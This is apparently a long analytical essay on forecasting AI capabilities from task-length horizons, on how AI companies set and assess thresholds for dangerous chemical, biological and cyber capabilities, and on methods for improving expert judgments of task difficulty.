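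Each extra point of messiness lowered success rates by about 8 percentage points among tasks of the same length. On the curve with β = 0.6, making a task half a doubling longer has about the same effect, so each point delays success by about two months at the current rate. Applying this to a research paper would add one to two years to a forecast based on length alone. That extrapolation is speculative, because METR had no tasks that messy and chose the 16 properties partly because it expected them to be hard for the models of the time.

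Messiness did not seem to slow progress. From January 2023 to May 2025, success rates on both messier and tidier tasks of under an hour rose by 40 percentage points. If that continued, forecasters could treat messiness as adding a fixed delay before AI solves a task.

Forecasters can't yet calculate a delay for some kinds of judgment because they have no success rate to work from. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. If models always fail, forecasters can't use the data to estimate the point at which models succeed half the time. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, although Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on hard-to-score tasks.

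Problems that need a new idea are hard to place for a different reason. METR estimates a task's length from the times of people who finished it, and nobody has finished an open problem. Even a good estimate of the average time might not help, because a mathematician may find the idea on the first morning or never find it. METR saw something similar on a small scale. Two of the tasks that were hardest for models, relative to task length, involved guessing a hidden mathematical function when clues had to be used sparingly.

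Very long tasks are too expensive to time. Timing two people on each of 50 month-long tasks would take 16,700 hours of work, compared with the 2,529 hours of human attempts behind METR's original horizons. Many people would also give up. More than half of the attempts on many of METR's longer tasks failed, so its measured times come from the people who did best and are probably too short.

Human time may also stop measuring difficulty at this length. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since people could divide them up. Cotra argues that large software projects are partly like this. An hour spent debugging one program is hard to share, but a team can split a project of several months into pieces of a few weeks or less. If AI systems can divide the work just as well, they may be able to complete a six-month project soon after they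 can do its longest piece. A forecast based on an expert's correct estimate of six months would then be too late. Cotra expects that dividing the work won't fully succeed, because people on a project need to understand the whole of it, and working out how to divide six months of work might take two months.

A colleague of Cotra's suggested asking instead how long a large team would need. That seems better for software projects, but it would barely change the estimate for a problem that depends on one person's insight.

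### Different fields, different trends

METR expects time horizons to range over several orders of magnitude across all valuable work. If a field lags software by a factor of 1,000 but improves at the same rate, it is ten doublings, or three years, behind. METR later found similar exponential trends in other fields, which would let forecasters correct for the lag. But more recently, Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in AI progress was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers and AI companies have focused their training.

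*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts based on METR's horizons with data from OpenAI and Google on AI's success at real work inside the companies. At 80% success, the forecast horizons were 33 times as long as the one at OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one at Google. If both kinds of horizon grew at the same rate, real work would lag the forecasts by about a year and a half. But OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the forecasts between June and October, so the lag may be growing. Naam estimated these models' horizons from their scores on other benchmarks, not from METR's own measurements, and the conversion could account for some of the gap.

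The trend could also speed up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports the assessment's conclusion that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can't check this well, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. If the horizon began to double every 1.8 months, a model would reach the 167-hour task in under five months instead of nine and a half, and misjudging the task's length by a factor of ten would shift the forecast by only six months.

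### Working backwards from model results

BRIDGE, the method from Liu and colleagues, estimates how long a task takes people from how well models do on it, using METR's timed tasks as the reference. Each extra unit of difficulty for AI multiplies the estimated human time by 2.26, so a task two units harder than a one-hour task should take people about five hours. On METR's tasks, difficulty for AI explained 81% of the variation in the logarithm of human time.

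Liu and colleagues tested the conversion on Cybench by comparing its estimates with the fastest recorded human solution times. The estimates explained 45% of the variation in those times, and 92.3% were within a factor of two. At the current rate, an error within a factor of two moves a forecast by at most 3.6 months.

The second figure is less impressive than it sounds. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the two figures together imply that the tasks didn't differ much in length, and that guessing the average length for every task would have been within a factor of two about 80% of the time. Liu and colleagues also left out the unsolved tasks, which were probably among the longest.

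BRIDGE estimated task times better than two language models, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, which worked from descriptions of the tasks. The language models put the security tasks in roughly the right order but consistently overestimated how long they took, and their estimates for software repairs were close together. *WeirdML Time Horizons* relies on language-model estimates of this kind for another benchmark, and acknowledges that it has no true times to compare them with.

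BRIDGE estimates a doubling time of about six months, close to METR's original estimate of seven. The two estimates are only partly independent, because BRIDGE uses METR's human times for the conversion and includes many of the same model results.

A forecaster can use BRIDGE to add tasks to the scale with little effort, but can rarely use it to place the target task, because usually no model has solved that task.

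### Human time or model scores?

Forecasters could extrapolate AI scores without using human difficulty. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one scale for comparing models over time. Nobody has to time the tasks or estimate how long they take, so the index can draw on far more evidence about the speed of progress than METR's few hundred tasks provide. It also avoids the question of whether how long a task takes people reflects how hard it is for AI.

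Extrapolating model scores is probably a better way to forecast a score on an existing benchmark. Using human time would only add a conversion, which would introduce its own errors.

But a manager can't tell from a higher index score alone whether a model could take over a month-long project. Someone must first decide which score corresponds to the project, which is again a judgment of difficulty, in a unit few people have any feeling for. Most engineers have never had to judge whether a project belongs at 150 or 170 on an index, though they can compare it with others that took three weeks or three months.

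Forecasters can also combine the two approaches. They can use model scores to track how fast AI is improving in the relevant field, and ask a specialist to estimate how long the target would take a skilled newcomer, the kind of person whose times METR measures. For a messy project that nobody has turned into a benchmark, the specialist's estimate may be the only way to place the target on a scale of difficulty, and the forecaster should then move the predicted date later to account for the messiness.

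## Can expert difficulty judgments set thresholds for dangerous capabilities?

AI companies judge how hard tasks are when deciding, for example, whether to release a model that might help somebody make a weapon. These decisions are harder to undo than a forecast, which may be a year out but can be revised. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each defined capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which they require stronger safeguards. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, company policies of this kind have also served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

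Experts help write the thresholds and decide whether a model has reached them. Their judgment can help a company decide when to start taking precautions, but it alone is weak evidence that a model is safe.

### Four judgments behind one threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a threshold, which the company calls CB-2, for AI that could stand in for the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons. A model reaches it if a well-funded team could use the model instead of recruiting one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. Nobody can safely test this from start to finish, so experts have to make four judgments:

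1. They choose safer tasks to stand in for the dangerous one.
2. They rate how hard those tasks are, usually by comparison with what people can do.
3. They estimate how much a model that passes them would help an attacker.
4. They decide whether the model, taken as a whole, falls short of the threshold.

One of the stand-ins is the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about problems in virology experiments. Anthropic counts a score on this test as notable if it matches the human experts' average of 22.1%, according to the system card, or report, it published with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The model scored 57.4%. Anthropic also rated results on some AI research tasks by how long a person would need to achieve them. On one task, making a program run 4 times faster counts as an hour's work, 200 times faster as eight hours and 300 times faster as forty. Mythos Preview made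 the program run 399 times faster.

Some cut-offs come from a judgment much like an Angoff panel's. CoBench is an internal test in which a model has to find the causes of real engineering problems that Anthropic's staff solved. Anthropic thinks that a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%. To set such a figure, somebody has to imagine a model that is just good enough and estimate its score, as an Angoff judge does for a borderline student. But nobody has yet seen a model that can replace a research staff, so the estimate can't draw on the kind of experience examiners have with borderline students.

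OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines two capability levels. A model with "High" capability could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and one with "Critical" capability could create new ones. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends the safeguards. Google DeepMind (2024) introduced "critical capability levels" and early-warning tests meant to show when a model is getting close to one. A commentary on the latest version of its framework, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, describes it as an improvement but says it still relies on the company's own judgment, with little accountability to outsiders.

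Companies can also change a threshold's meaning when models get close to it. In April, CB-2 covered models that could "significantly help" skilled attackers to develop new weapons. Anthropic acknowledged that, read literally, many models already did this by making people more productive. It said it had meant something closer to constant access to a world-leading expert, and that it would probably revise the policy. The July version has the narrower wording about replacing scarce specialists. This may well describe the danger better, but Anthropic adopted it after models had arguably met the old threshold, much as Epoch AI found an open problem less notable after AI had solved it. Anthropic also says it can't yet specify in advance which tests will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold, so much depends on the fourth judgment.

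### A 3% estimate that should have been 10%

A company can make two mistakes about a threshold. It can miss a real danger, or it can add costly safeguards to a model that didn't need them. Suppose a false alarm costs 1 unit and a missed danger costs 20, and that the safeguards work. If p is the probability that the model is dangerous, going without safeguards has an expected cost of 20p, and adding them has an expected cost of 1 − p. Safeguards are the cheaper choice when

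20p > 1 − p, or p > 1/21, which is about 5%.

| Chance that the model is dangerous | Expected cost with safeguards | Expected cost without |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 2.00 |

An expert who says 3% when the correct figure is 10% therefore reverses the company's decision. The company releases the model without safeguards, which raises its expected cost from 0.90 to 2.00.

This mistake barely affects the usual accuracy scores. If the true chance is 10%, a forecast of 3% worsens the expected Brier score by 0.07², or 0.0049. A forecast of 40% when the true chance is 60% worsens it by 0.04, about eight times as much, yet both numbers are far above 5% and lead to the same decision. So a forecaster with an excellent overall record might still be too inaccurate for this job if that record comes mostly from questions with mid-range probabilities.

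Seven percentage points is also a small error for expert judgment. The exam judges described earlier were typically off by more than that on single questions.

The ratio of 20 is itself a guess. If a missed danger is 5 times as bad as a false alarm, safeguards are worthwhile when the probability of danger is above 17%, and if it is 100 times as bad, above 1%. Virologists and engineers have no special authority on this ratio, because it depends on how much weight people give to a catastrophe compared with delays and lost benefits. It would be better to ask experts only for the probability and have the company or a regulator state the ratio openly.

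A company can build the asymmetry into its rules by asking whether it can rule out a danger, rather than whether the danger is likely. OpenAI did this in August 2026 with Astra, a model it had not yet released. According to *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), test results and expert assessments led OpenAI to conclude that it could not rule out the Critical level for cyberattacks. It then treated the model as if it might have reached that level.

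The precautions disrupted OpenAI's work. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training for its latest models and a longer hold on its largest planned training run. Much of the work involving Astra stopped until it could meet stricter security rules, and the new monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. Some of these measures responded to a separate security incident involving the company Hugging Face, so the judgment about Astra doesn't account for all of the disruption. Still, the episode shows that false alarms can be disruptive enough for a company to want to avoid them.

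### Asking the staff

In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The model had done too well on most of the company's automated tests for those tests to rule anything out, so Anthropic based its conclusion mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it.

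The lowest answer the employees could choose was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) points out that the risk could be anywhere from 0% to 50%. With a decision threshold near 5%, employees who put the chance at 1% and at 40% would choose the same answer, although their estimates would lead to opposite decisions. METR suggested adding an option for chances below 1%, or letting people write any percentage.

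Five of the 16 employees at first chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of them never directly answered the question again. METR had no reason to think the company had strongly pressured anyone. But following up only on the worrying answers can move the result in only one direction, because the company would not have contacted an employee who misread the question and answered "Unlikely". Employees also read in the survey's opening line that it was one of the company's main inputs on ruling the threshold out or in, and one heading was about abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR thought this framing might make people somewhat more likely to give answers that ruled the threshold out.

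METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on its own tests rather than the survey, and on the fact that people had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating an important field of research.

In April, Anthropic surveyed 18 employees about Claude Mythos Preview and didn't follow up. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so with three more months of work on its tools. The average is at least (1 + 4 × 0.5)/18, or 17%, even if the other 13 were certain it couldn't. This is well above 5%, but it isn't the chance that the model had crossed the threshold, which requires AI to replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers or to roughly double the pace of AI progress. Asking about entry-level staff gives a margin of safety, because a model that can't replace them can't replace senior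 staff either. By April, that margin was getting small. Anthropic's final decision rested mainly on everyday use of the model and on a judgment by the employee in charge of the policy, which the company admitted was hard to explain to outsiders.

Staff can overestimate AI's capabilities too. Their estimates of how much Opus 4.6 raised their productivity ranged from 30% to 700%, according to the system card as quoted in *The Memo* (2026). For Mythos Preview, the typical estimate was about a fourfold increase. Anthropic reports in a later system card that METR suspected this was too high. METR had reason to be sceptical, because it had found in 2025 that developers believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

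### A handful of weapons experts

For biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic asks outside specialists to work with a model and rate how much it helps, from 0 (no more than a textbook or simple web search) to 4 (insights comparable to a world-leading expert's). Anthropic set the cut-offs for Mythos Preview in advance. A median of 2 would be a meaningful sign of CB-1, the lower threshold, at which a model could help people with basic training make known weapons. Ratings of 4 from at least a third of the experts, and at least three people, would be a meaningful sign of CB-2, the higher threshold. The median was 2, and no expert gave a 4.

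Whether such a rule would catch a dangerous model depends on how reliably the experts recognise one. Suppose a model deserves a 4 and 12 experts rate it independently, so four of them must give it a 4 to raise the alarm. If each expert has an even chance of doing so, the panel raises the alarm 93% of the time. If each has only a one-in-three chance, that falls to 61%. If a missed danger is much worse than a false alarm, it would make sense to act on fewer high ratings.

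The experts also disagree. When three chemistry specialists rated Claude Mythos 5.1 later in 2026, two gave it a 3, meaning comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and the third gave it a 0. They may have applied different standards, used the model differently, or asked about different parts of chemistry, and three ratings are too few to tell which. An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agrees that the model probably falls short of CB-2 but objects that the decision depends too much on subjective ratings from perhaps fewer than ten people. It also raises the concern that Anthropic disclosed no independent check of this decision, although METR had examined the model's research abilities.

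Some experts who tested Mythos Preview noticed that it seemed to help most where the user knew least. One of them cautioned that people may miss a model's mistakes outside their own field. If so, specialists will underrate the model in the subjects they know best or overrate it in others, and the average rating will depend on which subjects they tried.

One exercise with Mythos 5.1 suggests more danger than the ratings do. Five biologists, each paired with somebody skilled at using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Two teams included specialists in plant disease, and the other three had only generalists. The specialists scored slightly higher overall, but graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Anthropic accepts that the generalists largely made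 up for their lack of expertise, but it concluded that the model could not replace scarce specialists in weapons development because it had few original ideas, showed poor strategic judgment and made mistakes that only experts would catch. The exercise involved five teams and a harmless task, so it doesn't refute that conclusion, but it does make the conclusion less certain. Anthropic had already called the same decision about the previous model, Mythos 5, "a much less clear judgment" than before.

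A judgment about whether one model meets a threshold can also settle the question for several others. Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model from October 2026, underwent only automated tests for chemical and biological risks. Anthropic (2026) estimated that its abilities were well below those of stronger models that had not met CB-2, and concluded that Haiku 5.5 didn't meet it either. This inference is reasonable if dangerous ability rises steadily with general ability. But Haiku 5.5 did better than Mythos 5.1 on one part of one biology test, so the models don't rank in the same order on every skill. Any mistake about the strongest model would also carry over to the weaker ones.

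### What virologists and forecasters expected

Before a company can use a test such as the Virology Capabilities Test as a warning sign, someone has to estimate what passing it would mean. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarised the largest survey on this question up to then. In the survey, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and then how that chance would change if AI reached certain abilities.

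The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year, or 1.5% if AI matched the best of several teams of virologists on the test. Most participants didn't expect this until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025, within months of the survey.

The two risk figures are compatible only if AI was unlikely to reach that level soon. Someone who gave both median answers could consistently put the chance of that at no more than 0.3/1.5, or 20%. Once AI reached that level, that person should have raised the overall estimate from 0.3% to 1.5%. The extra 1.2 percentage points mean at least 1,200 more expected deaths a year. If we take the experts' answers at face value, they therefore underestimated the current risk by a factor of five because they misjudged when AI would pass a test.

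There is some reason not to. After o3 had passed the test, a later survey asked 77 people a similar question, again a mix of specialists and superforecasters. The median was again 0.3%, although the definition now included outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. They weren't the same people, and some may not have heard about o3. But experts may also exaggerate the importance of a hypothetical result and then give it little weight when it happens. A company that had based its safeguards on the 1.5% estimate would have been relying on a figure that forecasters may no longer have held.

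These forecasters disagreed widely. A quarter of them put the risk below 0.005%, and another quarter put it above 1%, more than 200 times as high.

The second survey was mainly meant to predict the results of an experiment. Active Site, a nonprofit that tests AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks related to reconstructing a virus. Some could use only the internet, while others could also use language models from mid-2025. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues compare the forecasts with the share of novices who completed all three core tasks.

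| Group | Forecast, internet only | Forecast, with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

This time the forecasters expected too much of AI. The virologists were furthest off, but most of their error came from overestimating novices, 30% of whom they expected to succeed without AI. They seem to have forgotten how hard laboratory work is for beginners, as other experts have in studies of the expert blind spot. They expected AI to raise the success rate by only about a third, while the superforecasters expected AI to double it. The comparison is rough because there were only 17 virologists, but it suggests that the people who were worst at judging the novices weren't necessarily worst at judging the AI.

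Experts predicted that AI would answer the hard virology questions on the written test several years later than it did. They also expected it to help with laboratory work much too early, overestimating how useful its answers would be to someone at the bench. A company therefore can't correct their forecasts by assuming that experts always underestimate AI.

### From hacking contests to risk estimates

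Computer security has better measurements of task difficulty. Cybench, one of the benchmarks in the forecasts discussed earlier, takes its tasks from hacking contests, where the organisers record when each team solves each problem. A task's first-solve time is how long the fastest team took. These times come from skilled people who were trying to win, and they don't depend on anyone rating the task.

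The time until the first team solves a task measures its difficulty only indirectly, because it also depends on how many teams enter and how good they are. If teams work independently and each team's solving time follows an exponential distribution with an average of 10 hours, the first solution takes an average of 30 minutes with 20 teams and 3 minutes with 200. In real contests, teams need some minimum time to read the task, so the effect is usually smaller, but the same task can still look much easier in a bigger contest. Teams also choose the order in which they attempt tasks, so an easy task that everyone leaves until last will have a long first-solve time.

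*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) uses Cybench tasks to connect test results with risk. Security experts see the hardest task that a hypothetical AI model can solve, then estimate the chance that a criminal group with access to the model would succeed in developing and using malware. They repeat this for harder tasks, producing a curve that converts a model's benchmark performance into a probability of harm.

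This is a sensible division of work, because the contests supply the order of difficulty and the experts judge only what that difficulty would mean for an attacker. But the experts' judgment is a guess about events they rarely see, and no measured result can show whether 20% or 40% was right. The experts discuss their estimates, and where they can't agree, the organisers combine the numbers with a formula. The choice of formula can matter as much as the model's score. For instance, estimates of 2%, 4% and 30% have a median of 4% and an average of 12%, which fall on opposite sides of a 5% threshold.

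A later model from the research group SaferAI, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), shows how to place a real AI system on such a curve when only its total score is known. In its example, a system solved 20 tasks in a run that omitted 5 of Cybench's 42. SaferAI assumes that the system would have failed those five, which gives 20/42, or 48%. It then assumes that the system solved the 48% of tasks with the shortest first-solve times, all under 21 minutes, and looks up the experts' estimate for the hardest of these tasks that they had considered.

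The first assumption is called conservative because it avoids overstating what the AI can do. For a danger threshold, though, the cautious assumption would be that the system solves all five, which gives 25/42, or 60%. The second assumption also matters because first-solve times predict AI success only roughly, so a system that solves 20 tasks has probably missed some quick ones and solved some slow ones. If solving the slow ones is what makes a system useful to criminals, its total score understates the risk.

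The curve also stops at the hardest task, so once a model solves every task, any stronger model gets the same risk estimate, even if it is much more dangerous. Claude Mythos Preview reached 100% on Cybench in 2026.

### Margins, warnings and trials

Other tests have become less useful in the same way. Anthropic no longer runs its automated AI research tasks on its best models, because those models beat the strongest human results on many of them. The tests were useful while models failed them, since a model that can't do the simpler task almost certainly can't do the dangerous one. The company learns much less when a model passes, because the model may still lack other skills that the dangerous task requires. So as models become more capable, the decision depends less on measurements and more on the fourth judgment, which is the hardest to check.

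An early-warning test can help if its threshold is low enough. Google DeepMind gives its early-warning tests an "alert threshold" for this purpose. Suppose safeguards take six months to build and the length of task that AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months, METR's latest estimate. That length will grow by a factor of 2^(6/3.6), or 3.2, while the company builds the safeguards, so the alert has to come when a model can do tasks about a third as long as the dangerous one. If experts might also have overestimated the length of the dangerous task by a factor of ten, the alert should come at about a thirtieth of their estimate, which AI would reach 18 months before it reaches the estimate itself.

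This kind of margin protects against experts underestimating the pace of AI progress, because the company responds to what the model can do rather than to a forecast date. But an alarm that comes 18 months early may mean 18 months of unnecessary precautions. If alarms repeatedly come too early, people will stop taking them seriously.

Safeguards can also make it less important to know exactly how capable a model is. Anthropic says it is hard to be confident whether its models have crossed CB-1, and applies the corresponding protections anyway. It also restricted access to some of the biology research abilities of Mythos 5 and 5.1, though it had decided that neither model met CB-2. The 2025 survey suggests that precautions can greatly reduce the risk. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the median expert put the annual risk of a major epidemic at 1.25%. With safeguards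 against misuse of the models and compulsory screening by companies that sell synthetic DNA, the estimate fell to 0.4%, close to the baseline. The same experts' other forecasts were wrong by years, so the size of the benefit is uncertain, but the estimates would have to be far off for the safeguards to be pointless. The restrictions do make the models less useful to biologists doing legitimate work.

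Trials with human participants come closest to measuring the danger itself, so they best answer the objection that passing a test isn't the same as causing harm. In the Active Site trial, AI models that did well on written virology questions gave novices no detectable help in the laboratory. When the forecasters learned this, their median estimate of the risk of a major outbreak in 2028 fell only from 0.3% to 0.2%. They had also said in advance that if a future trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without, a fivefold difference, their median estimate would rise to 0.7%, about double the original 0.3%. They evidently thought that causing an epidemic requires many other things besides a successful experiment.

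The trial could have missed a real effect, though its results do rule out the virologists' figure of 40%. The percentages correspond to about four successes among 77 people with AI and five among 76 without. If AI had doubled the success rate, from 6.6% to about 13%, a trial of this size would have failed to find a statistically significant difference roughly 70% of the time.

Trials are also slow, and they test only the models available when they begin. Anthropic runs shorter ones, in which biologists have 16 hours to write a laboratory plan and graders count the critical mistakes. Biologists who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical mistakes out of 18, compared with 6.6 for those who used Opus 4.6. Anthropic would have considered an average below 1.8 notable, but that threshold is also a judgment. Even with a perfect plan, a novice would still have to do the laboratory work, which most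 of Active Site's participants failed to complete.

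## Which methods improve expert difficulty judgments?

Experts misjudge difficulty in several ways, and a method that corrects one kind of error usually doesn't correct the others. An expert may focus on the wrong features of a problem, use a stricter standard than colleagues, or rank the problems correctly but expect far too few to be solved. Researchers have spent decades trying to correct these errors in judgments of exam questions, and have only recently tried similar methods on predictions about AI.

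| Method | Error it mainly corrects | Where researchers have tried it |
|---|---|---|
| Training and feedback | Attention to the wrong features | Exams; lessons for ordinary users about a model's weak skills |
| Anchor items | Wrong overall level | Exams |
| Comparing pairs | Differences between strict and lenient judges | Exams; results of AI research |
| Averaging | Random errors by single judges | Exams; AI forecasts |
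| Structured discussion | Misread items and missing facts | Exams; estimates of AI risk, which nobody can check |
| Weighting judges by test questions | Influence of poor judges | Risk studies in other fields |
| Recalibration | Wrong level and spread of probabilities | General forecasting; hardly at all for experts' ratings of AI tasks |
| Demand rubrics | Vague ideas of what "difficult" means | AI |

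### Training and feedback

Feedback means telling judges how solvers did on the items they have just rated. A judge who thinks long questions are hard, and learns that they aren't, should rate the next set more accurately. Sayın and Bulut summarize earlier trials that found large gains. In a study of the English test for Israeli university applicants, the correlation between ratings and actual difficulty rose from 0.24 to 0.82 after feedback, and in another study it rose from 0.48 to 0.65.

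Their own trial is less encouraging. They kept the 24 of their 32 experts who had rated at least three of the six items correctly. Three professors then interviewed each expert online and compared what the expert had paid attention to with the real results. Afterwards the experts rated 34 new items, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with real difficulty, no better than that of untrained raters in the exam research. With only 34 items, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.65. We can't tell how much the feedback helped, because the trial had no control group and had already excluded the weakest experts.

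Among the features Sayın and Bulut examined, only the type of item affected real difficulty, with reading comprehension easier than grammar and reasoning. The experts' ratings did not reflect item type before the feedback, but they did afterwards. However, the experts still rated long items as harder, and they also began to take account of readability, which had no effect on how difficult students found the items.

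Bejar's test developers had much more practice, but it helped them surprisingly little. The ratings they made before discussion came no closer to one another over the first three sessions. Later they had the table of average difficulty for each kind of error. On the items that asked students to choose the best version of a sentence, the table alone predicted difficulty slightly better than the judges who were using it. When Bejar combined the ratings with the table, the combination predicted difficulty barely better than the better of the two alone.

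Trainers can teach experts to judge difficulty only if they know what makes problems difficult, and Bejar's judges never found a theory of difficulty to teach. The same problem arises with AI, since Stringham and colleagues found only one weakness in GPT-4o's skills to teach people about.

Feedback about AI has the practical advantage of being fast. Bejar needed results from close to 2,000 students to measure how hard an item was, whereas a model can attempt a hundred items ten times each overnight. A specialist could get feedback on this month's model within a day, though that feedback might be out of date a few months later.

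### Showing judges some real results

Judges estimating a solve rate need some idea of what is normal, which anchor items provide. The organizers show each judge, say, ten items with known solve rates between 15% and 90%, and the judge looks for the two that the new item falls between in difficulty.

Ronald Hambleton and colleagues developed a method of this kind for the LSAT, the American law school admission test. According to Sayın and Bulut, the test specialists' estimates were off by about 11 to 13 percentage points on average after training, and the specialists found the statistics for the example items helpful. Goodwin's Angoff judges were off by about 12 points, so the example items may not have improved accuracy much, although the tests were too different for a close comparison.

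Some Angoff panels show judges the results for the items they are rating. In experiments published in 2009, Brian Clauser and colleagues gave judges on a medical licensing exam real results for some items and altered results for others. The judges changed their estimates substantially in both cases. So when estimates move towards the data in a second round, it may only mean that the judges trust the data.

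For predictions about AI, the anchors shown to judges have to be other problems from the same field, each with the model's success rate, because nobody needs to predict a result they already have. The anchors also have to cover a range of success rates. If the model solved all ten, the judge learns that it is strong but not where it starts to fail.

### Which of these two is harder?

In comparative judgment, a judge sees two items and says only which is harder. A strict judge and a lenient one can then give the same answers, because somebody who finds everything hard still has to pick one of the two. Researchers usually turn the answers into a scale with the Bradley-Terry model:

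P(A judged harder than B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(d_A − d_B)))

Here d_A and d_B are the perceived difficulties of the two items. This is the logistic formula again, with a second item in place of the solver. If judges call A harder than B 73% of the time, A is one unit above B. If they call B harder than C 88% of the time, B is two units above C. A is then three units above C, and the model predicts that judges would call A harder than C 95% of the time, even if nobody has compared the two.

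Experts don't need to compare every pair of problems. A list of 200 problems contains 19,900 pairs, but if each problem appears in ten comparisons, 1,000 comparisons are enough to connect all the problems. At two minutes each, the comparisons take about 33 hours in total, so a panel of ten could finish them in an afternoon.

*Estimating Item Difficulty With Comparative Judgments* (Attali, Saldivia and colleagues, 2014) argued that experts had done badly in earlier research because they rated each item separately. Its judges instead ordered sets of seven SAT mathematics questions by difficulty. For a typical set, one judge's order correlated at about 0.8 with real difficulty, the level Bejar had hoped to reach. Lorge and Kruglov had found a similar correlation, 0.84, in 1952, when four judges ranked 86 arithmetic questions.

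Other trials have gone much worse. Ofqual, the exam regulator in England, collected paired comparisons of the questions in six mathematics papers for 16-year-olds. The resulting scales correlated at only 0.26 to 0.57 with the results of the more than 5,000 candidates who took each paper. Giving a paper to one pupil would have provided about as much information. The correlation was 0.18 for a multiple-choice exam on road haulage and passenger transport.

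Much of this difference comes from how widely the items varied in difficulty. In the SAT sets, solve rates typically lay 28 points from the average, so judges could easily tell many of the questions apart. Even so, predictions based on the judges' order would typically have been wrong by 19 points. In the haulage exam, solve rates typically lay only 17 points from the average, and the typical error was also 17 points. The haulage panel therefore allowed slightly better predictions, despite its much lower correlation. On the six mathematics papers, the typical error was about 20 points, compared with about 22 for predicting the average every time.

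The errors didn't cancel out well over whole papers either. In 100 random splits of one mathematics paper into two halves, the half the judges considered harder was actually easier 28 times.

Comparisons also don't measure absolute difficulty. The Bradley-Terry scale measures how consistently judges pick the same problem as harder, not how often solvers fail. If every judge can see that one sum is slightly harder than another, the model will put them far apart, even if nearly every pupil can do both. To estimate solve rates, researchers have to include some problems with known solve rates (anchor items) in the comparisons and fit a line from perceived to real difficulty.

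I would still try asking experts which of two open research problems is harder. Their answers would help to show whether a problem is hard or the mathematician rating it is pessimistic, which the contributors' time guesses for FrontierMath: Open Problems can't do. But the judges need to understand both problems, and few people can say whether a question about knots is harder than one about prime numbers.

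### What ten judges add to one

Suppose the ratings of any two judges have a correlation of 0.3 with each other. The reliability of an average of k such judges is

reliability = 0.3k / (1 + 0.3(k − 1))

For ten judges this gives 3/3.7, or 0.81. The average ratings of a second panel of ten similar judges would correlate at 0.81 with those of the first.

Accuracy improves much less. If each judge's ratings also have a correlation of 0.3 with difficulty for an AI model, the average of ten judges has a correlation of 0.49, and the average of an unlimited number would reach only 0.55. Averaging doesn't remove errors that the judges share, for example because none of them knows that the model can search the web. It also doesn't correct a shared mistake about the overall level of difficulty.

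A panel can also fail because its members know too little for combining their judgments to help. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025), 25 language-model researchers compared pairs of ideas from published papers, such as two ways to get around a model's safety training, and predicted which had scored better on a set of benchmarks. Five researchers with a background in the topic judged each of 45 pairs, taking about nine minutes per pair. The majority was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), no better than chance.

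Individual researchers agreed with the majority of their five-person panel 75% of the time, not much more than the 69% expected if all five had tossed coins. Most of the disagreement was probably noise, and because the researchers' judgments reflected so little knowledge, a larger panel would hardly have done better.

### Discussion and weighting

Judges who talk to each other can correct a misread question or share a fact that only one of them knew, but they can also all adopt the most confident person's mistake. The Delphi method is meant to prevent this by having judges first give their estimates privately, then see the group's estimates and reasons without names, and then revise their own.

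Judges can agree more after a discussion without becoming more accurate, because they may only have come to share the same errors, as Bejar suspected his judges had. To check whether accuracy improved, organizers can include a few items with known results, keep the private estimates made before the discussion, and see whether the revised estimates are closer to those results.

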